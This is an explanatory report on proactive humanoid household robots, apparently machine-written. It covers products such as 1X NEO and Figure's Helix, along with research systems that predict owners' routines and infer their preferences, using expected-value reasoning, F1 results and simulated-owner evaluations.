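# Humanoid household robots that anticipate their owners' needs, and when they should defer to human judgement

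## What household robots do now

A humanoid household robot is a machine with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs that does housework in a private home. The building determines its shape more than the chores do, because door handles, stairs and worktops suit a human body. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, says that home robots have human-like limbs because of their surroundings. Robots have long worked in factories, and Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that five million industrial robots of all shapes were in operation in 2025. The home is a newer market, but The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) suggests that humanoids may go there first.

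People mostly ask humanoid household robots to do a particular job on demand, as they would a washing machine. Makers and researchers want a robot that learns how a household runs and helps without being asked. Such a robot makes choices that its owner (here, the person it serves) used to make, and it will get some of them wrong. This report therefore also covers deference, which means leaving a decision to a human, whether by asking first, accepting a veto or simply obeying.

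Reactive help follows a request. *Project Go-Big*, from the Californian robot maker Figure, includes an example, the spoken command "Go water the plants". Proactive help is help that the robot starts without being told what to do, for example by watering the plants when it detects dry soil. A robot that washes up at nine every evening because its owner set a schedule is still reactive, since the owner chose the chore. Proactive help comes in degrees, which matter once a robot starts predicting its owner's routine.

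### How the software divides the work

The software of these robots commonly has two parts that run at different speeds. A slower model interprets the scene and the request and decides what to do next. A faster vision-language-action model, or VLA, then turns images and words into movement. Given an image of a crumpled towel and the words "fold the towel", for example, it outputs a series of positions for the arms and fingers. Figure uses "VLA" for its whole system, including the slower model, so the term in a company's announcement may refer to all of this software or only the part that produces movement.

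*Helix*, Figure's first account of its design, calls the slow part System 2. The fast part, System 1, is a "visuomotor policy" that issues actions 200 times a second. In robotics, a policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each situation it can sense. For a towel, the rule might be "if you are holding one corner and the next hangs free, reach for the free one." Engineers don't have to write such rules out, because training can leave them implicit in the network's weights. Rules for larger choices are also policies, such as "start the dishwasher once the owner has gone to bed."

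Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a new third layer, System 0, beneath the other two. It keeps the robot balanced and runs 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human movement data, and it replaced about 109,000 lines of hand-written code. In a kitchen demonstration of all three layers, a robot walked to a dishwasher, unloaded it, stacked the dishes in cabinets, then reloaded the machine and started it. This took four minutes and 61 actions, with no human intervention. When its hands were full, the robot closed a drawer with its hip. The demonstration was a single filmed run, so it shows that the robot can do the job but not how often it succeeds. Figure's staff had already chosen the chore, and System 2 passed down goals within it, such as "Carry the bowls to the counter".

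A robot that picks its own chores needs a way to compare starting a chore with doing nothing. The standard way is to calculate the expected value of each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

EV(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × value(outcome)

Suppose clearing away a cup is worth +1 if the owner has finished with it and −2 if she has not. If there is a 90% chance that she has finished, clearing the cup has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, compared with 0 for leaving it. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to get the 90% and the −2 right.

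### Products in December 2026

The Norwegian-American company 1X opened orders for its home robot, NEO, on 28 October 2025. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch announcement, lists the robot at $20,000 for early-access purchase with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month for a subscription that ships later. The order page also lists a refundable $200 deposit. 1X will supply American customers first and expand to other markets from 2027.

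More than a year later, it is still unclear whether any customer has a NEO. In July 2026 Mielnik expected the first robots in American homes at the end of the year. At the start of October Salvador described 1X as still taking pre-orders, and treated the delivery dates as company plans. On 3 November the technology writer Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, called NEO "upcoming" and repeated the chief executive's promise that it would reach homes that year. None of the three mentions a delivery to a customer, though some robots may have been delivered since.

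Early buyers will also get an unfinished machine. By Salvador's account, 1X promises "basic autonomy" on arrival, and owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide NEO remotely through any chore it does not yet know. In this arrangement, called teleoperation, a person in another city might steer NEO's hands to load an unfamiliar washing machine. 1X presents these sessions as both training for the robot and a way to get the job done. They also let a stranger see and act inside the home, which raises questions of privacy and power. And they make it harder to judge what the robot can do, since a folded shirt is weak evidence about NEO's software if a person did the folding. Salvador argues, rightly, it seems, that any assessment of the robot's autonomy or cost must count the operator's involvement.

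The hardware seems further along than the software. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes NEO's tendon-driven hands, which can sense touch and control their force, but concludes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

Reliability is difficult in a home largely because no two homes are alike. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds models for robots, argues in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in robotics is performing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, rather than agility or dexterity. Figure's test of its latest model, Helix 2.5, is the most direct attempt to measure this on a humanoid. On 17 September 2026 Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks in them "without any new training". The three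 tasks were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels.

Figure's robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿). A second model, with the same design and task-specific training, completed 9%. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) gives 8%. The only difference was that the second model had no preliminary training on Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour, so there is good reason to credit the dataset with the improvement. Figure builds Index by paying people to film themselves doing chores (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*).

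*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology desk, describes the strict scoring Figure used in its trials. To pass the tidying task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Towels had to be folded and in the basket, and a bed's pillows and duvet corners had to lie flat in its top third. Figure gave no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a human made the trial a failure. An AI model and human reviewers confirmed that none of the objects appeared in the task-specific data, and staff then laid them out before each trial.

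The 56% result comes from 420 trials, so the margin of sampling error is about five percentage points either way, and somewhat more if trials in the same home tend to succeed or fail together. The larger limit is that the trial tested the robot with new houses, toys and bedding but not new chores. Figure had trained it on all three chores using data from other places. GeekPark (极客公园) reports in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that some of the company's peers say the model does not generalise at all. That looks too strong if it means new rooms and new objects, where a rise from 9% to 56% is hard to explain away.

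Speed is a smaller problem, but an owner would notice it. In Figure's demonstration videos, the robot picked up a roomful of scattered objects in about a minute and a half, retrying from another angle when it failed to grasp the last one. But four towels took it more than five minutes, Zhidongxi (智东西) noted in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

Other trials in homes are more limited. Before Helix 2.5, Figure recorded first-person video as people went about their business in homes owned by the property company Brookfield. Helix learned from that footage alone, with no robot demonstrations, to walk through cluttered rooms to wherever a spoken command sent it. Some 1X employees have taken home NEO heads without bodies. In a video that Koetsier describes, someone asks one of these heads, a factory reject, to pick a film, and it navigates the television's menus and starts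 *The Lord of the Rings*. The person handed over a choice as well as a task, but the choice was low-risk, since anyone who dislikes the film can turn it off.

### What makers advertise and what they have shown

1X advertises NEO for more than chores. Jang and colleagues describe a memory that lets NEO recall earlier conversations and adapt its responses over time. They say that NEO can recognise the ingredients on a kitchen counter and suggest dishes, keep grocery lists, schedule appointments and set reminders for birthdays. They add that, from the first day, it will open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night.

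Phones and smart speakers already do much of this, and Koetsier remarks that NEO's head contains everything one would expect of a good smart display. Any of these features may turn out to work, but the announcement gives no trial counts, error rates or data on how often owners welcomed a suggestion. It also leaves unclear which features are proactive. Turning off the lights at night could mean carrying out a standing instruction, which is reactive. It could also mean inferring that everyone has gone to bed, which will sometimes be wrong because someone is still reading in the living room. A grocery list is a similar case. Adding milk to the list by mistake costs the owner nothing, but buying the milk spends her money, so the robot needs an authority to buy it that it doesn't need to add it to a list.

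According to the announcement, NEO will move around the home "to provide help where needed", which means somebody has to judge where help is needed. In Figure's trials, the company made that judgement in advance. Its staff scattered toys in houses rented for the purpose and told the robot to collect them, and presumably no resident had a view on whether the toys should stay on the floor. In a family home, fifteen toys on a carpet may be a mess, or they may be a railway that a child means to finish after supper. A robot that cleared them all away would succeed under Figure's rules in either case.

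So the makers have measured skill at chores, at least for three of them, and have hardly measured judgement about which chores to do unasked. It would be convenient if progress on the first brought the second along with it. The cup shows why it need not. Let p be the probability that the owner wants the cup gone, and q the probability that the robot completes the job, and assume generously that a failed attempt does no harm. With the same values as before, the expected value of clearing the cup unasked is

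q × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2)) = q × (3p − 2)

The expected value is positive only if p, the probability that the robot is right about what its owner wants, exceeds two thirds, regardless of how often the robot completes the task. Koetsier wonders whether Figure can reach a success rate of 95% within months. If it does, right guesses will bring more benefit and wrong guesses will do more harm, because the robot will complete more of the tasks it attempts, including unwanted ones. For a robot that guesses right only half the time, the expected loss per cup rises from 0.28 at today's 56% success rate to 0.475 at 95%.

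Figure has published a number for q, but neither its announcements nor 1X's include a comparable number for p, which is harder to estimate because it depends on what a particular person wants on a particular evening. Even a reliable estimate of p would not be enough, because an owner may want more coffee in the house and still not want a robot to order it or to open her desk to look for the shopping list. What must a robot know, and what must it have permission to do, before it acts without being told?

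## Predicting an owner's routine

A robot can estimate p, the probability that an owner wants her cup cleared away, from her past behaviour. If she carried the cup to the sink soon after breakfast on 27 of the last 30 mornings, 90% is a sensible first guess for tomorrow. Such a pattern is a routine. *X-BCD* (2026), which describes software for spotting changes of behaviour in smart-home sensor data, defines a routine as a recurring way of behaving, with a recognisable pattern in what someone does and how. The person doesn't have to like the pattern, so someone who falls asleep on the sofa every night has a routine even if she wants to stop.

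Predicting a routine means estimating what the owner will do next, and when, from the current state of the home and a record of earlier days. Most of the work below predicts only which objects will move, where, and when. A typical prediction is that the bowl will move from the cupboard to the table between 8:00 and 8:30, and the robot helps by moving it there first. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from simulated homes. The main exception is a set of video recordings of one person at a desk.

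### Levels of help and how to measure it

Patel and Chernova (2026), two roboticists at Georgia Tech, give the most careful definition of the problem in *Robots That Take Initiative*. They treat the owner as someone who pursues goals, such as laying the table or watering the plants, because she values them, and who spends effort on every action toward them. How much she values a goal depends on the state of the home and on things the robot can't observe, such as hunger, tiredness or a visitor on the way. Patel and Chernova then sort robots by how much of this information is missing.

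At level 0, reactive assistance, the robot is given the owner's goal and her policy, meaning how she goes about achieving it. If the goal is a laid table and she always puts out the plates and then the glasses, the robot can bring the cutlery without getting in her way. At level 1, the robot is given the goal but not the policy, so it must infer from her past behaviour which part of the job she will do. At level 2, which Patel and Chernova call unprompted proactive assistance, it is given neither. If nobody has mentioned dinner, the robot must infer from the time and from previous evenings that the table will need laying.

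Level 0 is stricter than the everyday sense of "reactive" because it requires complete knowledge, which Patel and Chernova think exists only in rigid settings such as manufacturing. A robot that folds towels on command in an empty rented house comes close, since the command sets the goal and no one else is touching the towels. Patel and Chernova study level 2, the only level that fully relieves the owner of having to delegate.

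To judge a level 2 robot, they compare a day with the robot to the same day without it:

worth of the robot = ΔV − ΔC

Here ΔV is the change in the total value of the goals that the owner and robot complete, and ΔC is the change in their total effort. The robot's share of the effort, mostly wear and battery charge, is usually small enough to ignore. Suppose the owner normally makes six trips to the cupboards and fridge to prepare breakfast. The robot sets out the bowl and milk, which saves her two trips, but it also moves the cereal to the wrong shelf, which adds one. If she still eats the same breakfast, ΔV is 0 and ΔC is −1, so the robot saved her one trip overall.

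A robot can also raise ΔV by finishing something the owner would never have got round to, or by freeing her time for something better. Patel and Chernova imagine a busy person who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. Once the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she has time to make a vegetable omelette. In principle the cost term can also cover enjoyment, so a robot would score lower for making coffee for somebody who likes making it. The experiments leave most of this out, since they give every ordinary move the same cost and keep the owner's goals unchanged.

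### Inferring goals and copying habits

Level 2 systems have mostly taken one of two approaches. Goal-inference systems watch what the owner is doing, keep a probability for each goal she might have, and plan towards a goal once its probability is high enough. Bayes' rule gives the update:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose pasta and tea are equally likely at five o'clock, and the owner takes out a large pot on 80% of pasta evenings and during 5% of tea breaks. Seeing a large pot on the stove then raises the probability of pasta from 50% to about 94%, but by then she has started cooking. Patel and Chernova point out that systems that infer goals this way help only with the current task, and sometimes reach a conclusion too late to help. Someone also has to give them a full list of possible goals in advance. Because they ignore habits, they can't use the time of day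 to predict that she will want coffee at 8 a.m., or predict that she will want cream and sugar before she reaches for them.

Action-prediction systems learn from the owner's habits which object tends to be moved next, and the robot makes that move itself. They can work minutes or hours ahead, and nobody has to list any goals. However, they don't capture the purpose that connects the moves. For example, a system learns that a bowl, a spoon and a carton of milk tend to be moved at about half past eight, but not that they are all for breakfast.

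*Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) introduced SLaTe-PRO, an action-prediction system that later researchers compare their own systems against. It compresses each ten-minute snapshot of the home, and any label for the owner's activity, into a short list of numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, predicts how those numbers will change, and the software converts them back into predicted object movements over the next half hour.

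SLaTe-PRO was trained on 60 days of data from each of three simulated households in the HOMER+ dataset. Patel and Chernova built the original dataset, HOMER, for *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022). They crowdsourced daily schedules and step-by-step scripts separately, then sampled from both to generate days in a simulated four-room flat. HOMER+ covers 24 activities and adds variation within a household, such as oatmeal on some mornings and cereal on others.

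The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted moves that the owner really makes) with recall (the share of her moves that the system predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

SLaTe-PRO scored 0.57 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for its predecessor. Its score rose to 0.60 when it could ask the owner questions. Regular activities were much easier to predict. In one household, the time the owner used the toothpaste had a standard deviation of five minutes, and every system scored 0.97 on it. SLaTe-PRO scored 0.22 lower on activities whose start times varied by more than an hour than on those that varied by less than half an hour. Some choices, such as cereal or oatmeal, had no visible cue, so a system could only guess the more likely option.

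It's fair to wonder how much machinery the job needs. Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026), in *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, replaced most of it with counting. Their system, GLOBE, looks for earlier occasions on which the owner did the same things in the same order, and counts what came next:

P(next | recent sequence) = (times "next" followed the sequence) / (times anything followed the sequence)

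If GLOBE hasn't seen the exact sequence before, it tries a shorter one. It predicts the activity this way, then the object. If the most likely object has a probability below 0.5, GLOBE passes up to five of the top candidates to a language model, GPT-4.1, which picks one.

On HOMER+, GLOBE had a mean F1 of 0.73 and SLaTe-PRO 0.74. Gonzalez and colleagues score activities and objects together, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.57 above. GLOBE trained in about 8 seconds, while SLaTe-PRO took more than three hours, but calls to the language model made GLOBE about twice as slow at prediction time. Counting alone scored 0.72, so the language model added 0.01 on clean data. The language model alone scored 0.29, but this is a weak test of language models because it had none of the owner's history to work from.

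GLOBE's language model might be more useful in a messier home. Gonzalez and colleagues tested this by having a language model invent extra object movements by a person tidying up, a pet and a toddler, which they added to the data. GLOBE's mean F1 was higher than SLaTe-PRO's by 0.09, 0.20 and 0.05 respectively, though with the toddler it was worse at predicting objects. The researchers credit GLOBE's language model with some of this robustness, and accuracy dropped when GLOBE used it less often. But the comparison with SLaTe-PRO leaves out counting alone, which may account for much of the lead.

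Both systems assume that the owner's habits stay put. Bartoli, Doğan and Leite (2024), in *STREAK*, worked on a robot that has to learn new habits without losing old ones. Neural networks that train on fresh data tend to overwrite what they learned before, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. STREAK replays a small store of representative past examples and adds a penalty to the training objective:

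penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ,new − θᵢ,old)²

Each θᵢ is one of the network's parameters, Fᵢ estimates how important it was to the earlier predictions, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Parameters that mattered in the last household can therefore change only a little in the next. Bartoli and colleagues trained the system on one household after another, over more than 50 days of routines, and it kept its accuracy on the earlier households. It was designed to adapt from one family's habits to another's, but proved poorly equipped for changes that the robot itself causes.

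### How GAP works

Patel and Chernova's system, GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning), combines goal inference with habit. It works from a log of object movements, with lines such as "08:10 bowl: cupboard -> table". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small language model, divides each day's log into episodes and names the goal behind each one, so no person has to list the owner's goals. It reuses names where it can, merges duplicates and changes names that no longer fit. For example, "cereal for breakfast" becomes "cereal or oatmeal breakfast" once oatmeal appears in the log.

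GAP builds a task graph for each goal. Each node is a move, such as moving milk to the table, and each link gives the probability that one move follows another. GAP tracks what the owner is doing now with a particle filter, a set of 1,000 competing guesses about which goals are under way and how far along she is. When she moves something, GAP labels the move in each guess as the next step of a goal already under way, the start of a new goal, or a stray. It then keeps more copies of the guesses that explain the move well. If she reverses something the robot did, GAP gives less weight to the guesses in which that step was finished.

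A separate transformer predicts goals that the owner hasn't begun and their start times, in ten-minute steps. The planner collects candidate moves from both sources. It ranks a move lower if something else has to happen to that object first, and waits if it is too early. It also favours placements that the owner has built on before over ones she has reversed. A placement she has just rejected becomes less likely for the rest of the day. GAP retrains on the whole record every five days, giving recent days extra weight if that improves its predictions.

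The design tolerates frequent errors. The planner considers any move whose confidence exceeds 0.1, because that value saved the most moves in simulation. GAP also adjusts how early it acts, with a target of the owner reversing or overriding about a third of its placements. A real owner might not accept that many mistakes, depending on how much trouble each one causes, but that is a question of when to act rather than of prediction.

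### Testing with an owner who reacts

Earlier researchers had scored these systems offline, by comparing predictions with a fixed record of what the owner did. This method counts wrong predictions but doesn't capture their effects on the home, such as a mug left on the wrong shelf. Patel and Chernova therefore ran a closed-loop evaluation, in which the owner responds to what the robot does.

In one experiment, gpt-4o-mini played the owner in each of the three HOMER+ households, which were recreated in VirtualHome, a simulator of domestic activity. When the robot moved an object in a way that didn't match the owner's plans, the language model received the day's history and the owner's planned moves for the next two hours. It then chose whether she would accept the object's new position, undo the move, or redirect the object to where she would need it. In one prompt, the robot has put her laptop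 on the sofa when she means to work at her desk. The model was instructed to minimise the owner's effort, and to undo a move only if leaving the object would do harm, as with food that spoils, or if she had no foreseeable use for it.

SLaTe-PRO's F1 score fell from 0.634 offline to 0.216 in this test, and STREAK's fell from 0.677 to 0.002, so STREAK went from the better system to the worse one. Part of the drop comes from the test itself. Patel and Chernova also tested an oracle, a robot that knows the owner's coming moves perfectly and acts one time step ahead. It reached only 0.617, because it can't get ahead of several moves that the owner makes within the same step, so neither system could have matched its offline score. Still, SLaTe-PRO reached only about a third of the oracle's score, and STREAK scored close to zero.

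| System | Net moves saved | Moves disrupted | F1 | Net moves saved, scripted owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 0.216 | 16.6% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 0.002 | 20.3% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 0.076 | 19.5% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 0.388 | 30.8% |
| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 0.617 | 51.3% |

Net moves saved are the moves the robot spared the owner, minus those she made to undo its mistakes, as a share of the moves she made in a day without the robot. Disrupted moves are those she still made, but from wherever the robot had left the object. STREAK's −159.9% means that for every 100 moves in a day without the robot, the owner made about 160 extra ones, even after Patel and Chernova had limited STREAK to two actions per step to keep the simulation under control. GAP saved 17.7%, about 40% of the oracle's figure, and its results varied little between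 households.

The last column shows results for a second simulated owner, who follows a script and doesn't put things back. She fetches each object from wherever it is when she needs it. STREAK saves her a fifth of her moves, although it disrupts 48.3% of them. Whether STREAK helps or hinders therefore depends on how the experimenters model the owner. GAP beat every system except the oracle with both owners, which is better evidence for its design than the exact size of either saving.

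Errors compound because each one leaves the home less like anything in the training data. Suppose the robot puts a mug on the sofa and the owner carries it back to the cupboard. The log now contains two moves that aren't part of any routine. At the next retraining, the system may learn to expect mugs to move between the sofa and the cupboard at that hour, and so move the mug more often.

Patel and Chernova give a simple mathematical model of this. The robot errs at each step with probability ε, which starts at ε₀ and rises by a fixed amount k with each error. After (1 − ε₀)/k errors, it errs at every step. With a starting error rate of 10% and a rise of one percentage point per error, that takes 90 errors. Their bound puts this point within about 1,350 steps with 95% probability. The bound is cautious because it assumes that errors keep arriving at the starting rate. If they arrive faster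 as ε grows, a rough calculation gives about 230 steps. The model leaves out recovery. When an owner puts a mug back, for example, the robot can learn to leave it alone. Patel and Chernova attribute GAP's stability partly to this kind of learning and partly to its tracking of the owner's goals, which stay the same when she changes how she pursues them.

Dropping the rejected moves from the training data reduced net moves saved by 14.3 percentage points with the scripted owner. The researchers suspect that the cleaned record no longer resembled the home in which the robot was working. Two of the systems did better when they only watched until the final five days. GAP saved 36.1% of the scripted owner's moves rather than 30.8%, and SLaTe-PRO saved 24.2% rather than 16.6%. STREAK did worse, dropping to 0.4%.

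GAP still makes many mistakes. When the language model simulated the owner, GAP's precision was 0.62 for moves towards a current goal and 0.53 for preparations for a future one. If a wrong move causes the owner as much trouble as a right one saves, both kinds of help are worthwhile on average. If it causes twice as much, as with the cup, both precisions fall short of the required two thirds, and GAP would do better to leave things alone.

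A language model simulated the owner in all of these tests. The simulated owner never gets annoyed and has no letters she would rather keep private, and Patel and Chernova want studies with real users to check whether she is a realistic substitute. The model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than today's models. It was also the "language model alone" in the table, so its poor result of −174.5% is weak evidence of how a current model would perform as the robot.

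### A memory that changes every night

*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adapt a robot to its owner without retraining a network. Its Procedural Assistance Memory (PAM) is a short structured text that divides one person's routine into phases, such as preparing a meal, eating and working. A phase can include triggers, each paired with an action. For example, when the person pours cereal, the robot brings the milk. The text also lists the events that mark a change of phase, such as picking up a spoon.

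Once a second, a vision-language model reads the memory and recent camera frames and outputs either a task or no action. A separate vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the robot's arm. At the end of the day, the vision-language model reviews the day's video and revises the memory. If the person did something by hand that the robot could have done, the model generally treats this as a missed opportunity and adds a rule or makes an existing trigger fire earlier.

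Lee and colleagues tested the predictions on recordings of one person repeating a morning desk routine on five days, for about four minutes a day. The six tasks were to bring the cereal, bring the milk, put each away, put away the empty bowl and throw out a used wet wipe. The researchers labelled 1,146 frames, one for each second, with the correct task or "no action". The average delay before PAM proposed a task that was due fell from about 5 seconds on the first day to about 1 second on the fifth. In a second routine, built around vitamins and a can of Coke, it fell from about 17 seconds to 10. The systems without a memory missed most of the chances to help and hardly improved.

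The phases seem to improve the model's predictions. In a version with only a flat list of rules, the nightly revision added "person holds the bowl" as a cue for bringing milk, and the system kept proposing milk while the person was eating. With phases, the milk rule belongs to the meal preparation phase, and the model did not interrupt the person while they ate.

PAM also raised more false alarms than the cautious systems. On the fifth day, it correctly proposed nothing in 74% of the frames where no action was needed, compared with 85% for the same model without a memory and at least 99% for the two cautious systems. PAM's figure had been 90% on the first day, so it became more intrusive as it learned. Each frame is one second of video, so one brief misreading can produce several errors. Lee and colleagues trace many of the false alarms to moments when the person handled an object without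 going on to use it. They think the robot should often ask in such cases, but PAM has no way to do so.

On a real arm, the full system completed 41 of 60 attempts at the six tasks. The prediction scores, however, come from recordings, in which people can't react to what the robot does, for example by pushing the milk away. PAM has not yet been given the kind of test in which STREAK's performance collapsed.

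Lee and colleagues tested a change of routine by giving the vitamin recordings to a model whose memory had been built on the cereal routine. On the first day, it identified fewer of the due tasks than the model with no memory, because the old rules led to errors. After one nightly revision of its memory, it had roughly caught up with a model whose memory was built from scratch on the new routine. When the routine changed from vitamins to cereal, catching up took until the third day.

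### When the routine breaks

That experiment replaced one complete routine with another, which then stayed in place. An illness is harder because the old routine comes back. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulated ten households in which one resident fell ill, stayed at home for ten days and recovered. The robot only had to find objects on request, but anticipating needs depends on the same knowledge of who puts what where. Nobody told the robot about the illness. On the first sick day, with every kind of memory tested, it looked in the right room first for only about a third of the objects whose usual place had changed. Accuracy fell by about as much again on the day the resident recovered.

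In a longer run with three households, the illness returned after eight healthy days. Performance dropped about half as much as it had the first time for memories that kept the raw record of where the robot had seen things. It dropped almost as much as before for memories that kept only written summaries, which a language model revised each night much as in PAM. With so few households, Wang and Srivastava treat this only as a sign of the effect's direction, but the notes suggest a reason. In the ten-household run, 426 notes correctly placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, and none of them mentioned that anyone was ill. When the researchers supplied the cause, the system predicted well where the patient's things would go, but in seven of eight runs a later revision deleted the cause.

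GAP keeps its whole log, which should help it the second time the owner has a fever. But it retrains only every five days, so a three-day fever could start and end between two retrainings. Until it retrains, the robot would have to rely on its estimate of the owner's current goal and on her rejections.

A holiday at home is a milder problem, and the owner could simply tell the robot about it if the robot had a way to use that information. Otherwise the robot has to work out that Wednesday is a day off. *X-BCD* uses the example of someone whose separate weekday and weekend sleep routines merge into one. Software can recognise such a merger, but X-BCD does so by analysing data it has already collected, which is too late for the first morning of a holiday. GAP's inputs include the time of day but apparently not the day of the week. If the owner goes away, GAP also loses its main source of correction,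 because it learns from what she does with the things it has moved. Milk that the robot sets out at 8:20 would stay on the table until somebody came home.

A new baby permanently changes the household and removes much of the regularity that prediction depends on. The toddler in Gonzalez and colleagues' data is a source of noise for the software to ignore, but a parent who warms a bottle at 3 a.m. has a new goal that the robot should learn. GAP can add goals to its list, but it would miss this one because its day runs from 6 a.m. to midnight. Engineers could easily extend those hours. They would have more trouble with start times that vary by hours, where SLaTe-PRO was weakest, and with two adults who take turns, since GAP models a single owner.

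A robot's help can be unwelcome even when its prediction is right, because the owner may be trying to break the habit it predicted. In one of the daily logs that Patel and Chernova print, the owner takes a wine glass from the cupboard to the table at 7:30 p.m. Suppose she has since decided to stop drinking during the week, but the robot has already put the glass out for her. If she gives in, the log records that the robot saved her a move, and the drink counts as further evidence of the habit. If she puts the glass back, the log records only that she undid one of the robot's moves, as it would if the robot had misplaced a remote control.

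Under Patel and Chernova's definition, a goal's value can depend on the owner's state of mind, so a robot using it could distinguish between these evenings. Their simulation doesn't allow this because it takes the owner's goals from the record of what she used to do. More accurate prediction would only make the robot bring the glass more punctually. To leave it in the cupboard, the robot would need to know what she wants, and her past evenings are poor evidence of that.

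## Inferring what the owner wants

An owner's preferences can differ from her routine, her needs and what she says. Suppose she eats lunch standing at the kitchen counter every day because her son's model aeroplane covers the table. A robot that has learned this routine brings her plate to the counter, although she would rather sit down. A need is something her health or safety depends on, whether or not she wants it. If her doctor has told her to drink more water but she hates it, a robot that brings her a glass every hour meets her need but ignores her preference.

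Owners' requests fail to capture their preferences mostly because they leave things out. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, give the example of "prepare an apple". The owner may want it washed, peeled and cut into eighths, but not say so because anyone who has lived with her knows it. A robot has to learn this another way, usually from what she has done before. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from simulations, online sorting tasks and laboratory studies of robot arms.

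### Behaviour as evidence

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number for how good each situation is, and trains a system to collect as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum:

value = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

The features are things the robot can measure, such as whether a book is on its shelf or how far the owner had to walk. The weights, θ, represent how much she cares about each feature, and the robot estimates them. If the engineers left out a feature that matters to her, the robot will attribute her choices to something else.

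Nobody picks the best option every time, so the robot also needs a model of how people fall short. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational:

P(action) = exp(value of action / β) / Σ exp(value of each option / β)

The number β sets how noisy the owner's choices are. Suppose one of two options is better by 1. She picks it 98% of the time when β is 0.25, 73% of the time when β is 1, and almost at random when β is 10. (Some papers multiply the values by β instead of dividing by it, so a higher β means less noise.) The larger the difference in value between the options, the less often she picks the worse one. Doubling both β and all the values leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the robot can't tell from her choices alone whether she cares a lot but chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully.

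Now take an owner who leaves a book open on the sofa on four evenings out of five. She may want it there, to pick up where she stopped. Or she may want it on the shelf but be too tired to get up. With β at 1, an owner who values having the book on the sofa by 1.4 leaves it there on about 80% of evenings. An owner who values having it on the shelf by 1, but for whom getting up costs 1.4, leaves it on about 60%. Starting from even odds, the robot compares how well each story predicts the five evenings:

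wants it left: 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082

wants it shelved but is tired: 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.052

P(wants it left) = 0.082 / (0.082 + 0.052) ≈ 61%

Five evenings have raised the robot's confidence from 50% to 61%. Both owners usually leave the book out, so another evening with the book on the sofa does little to tell them apart. At the same rate, the robot would need about 25 evenings to reach 90% and 32 to reach 95%. If the robot asks instead, and the owner's answers are right 95% of the time, a single "yes, leave it" raises its confidence from 61% to 97%.

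### What a home already shows

The same reasoning works for evidence other than watching someone act. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of feedback as noisily rational choices from different sets of options. The options may be ways of moving a robot's arm, a reward and a punishment, or all the states in which a person could have left her home.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a robot can infer what people want from the state of their home. For example, a robot arrives in a room where people have been living and finds an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. If an owner who didn't care about the vase had a 10% chance of breaking it each time she crossed the room, it would have only about a 4% chance of surviving 30 crossings. If an owner who did care would almost never break it, then a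 robot that started with even odds that she cares should raise that probability to about 96% on finding the vase intact.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for many features at once. It starts with a guess at the weights and simulates histories that could have left the room as the robot finds it. It then adjusts the weights to make that outcome more likely. In small simulated worlds, the robot walked around the vase without being told to. It also picked more apples after finding two in a basket.

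The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. The vase would have survived there whether or not she cared about it, so the robot didn't learn to avoid it and broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where she had started, because it then considered routes that passed the vase. It also has to assume how long she has lived there. If the assumed time is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, but it takes two apples as a sign that she has little interest in apples. Shah and colleagues gave the algorithm hand-written features and the rules of each world, which a robot in a real home would not have.

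### Generalising from a few examples

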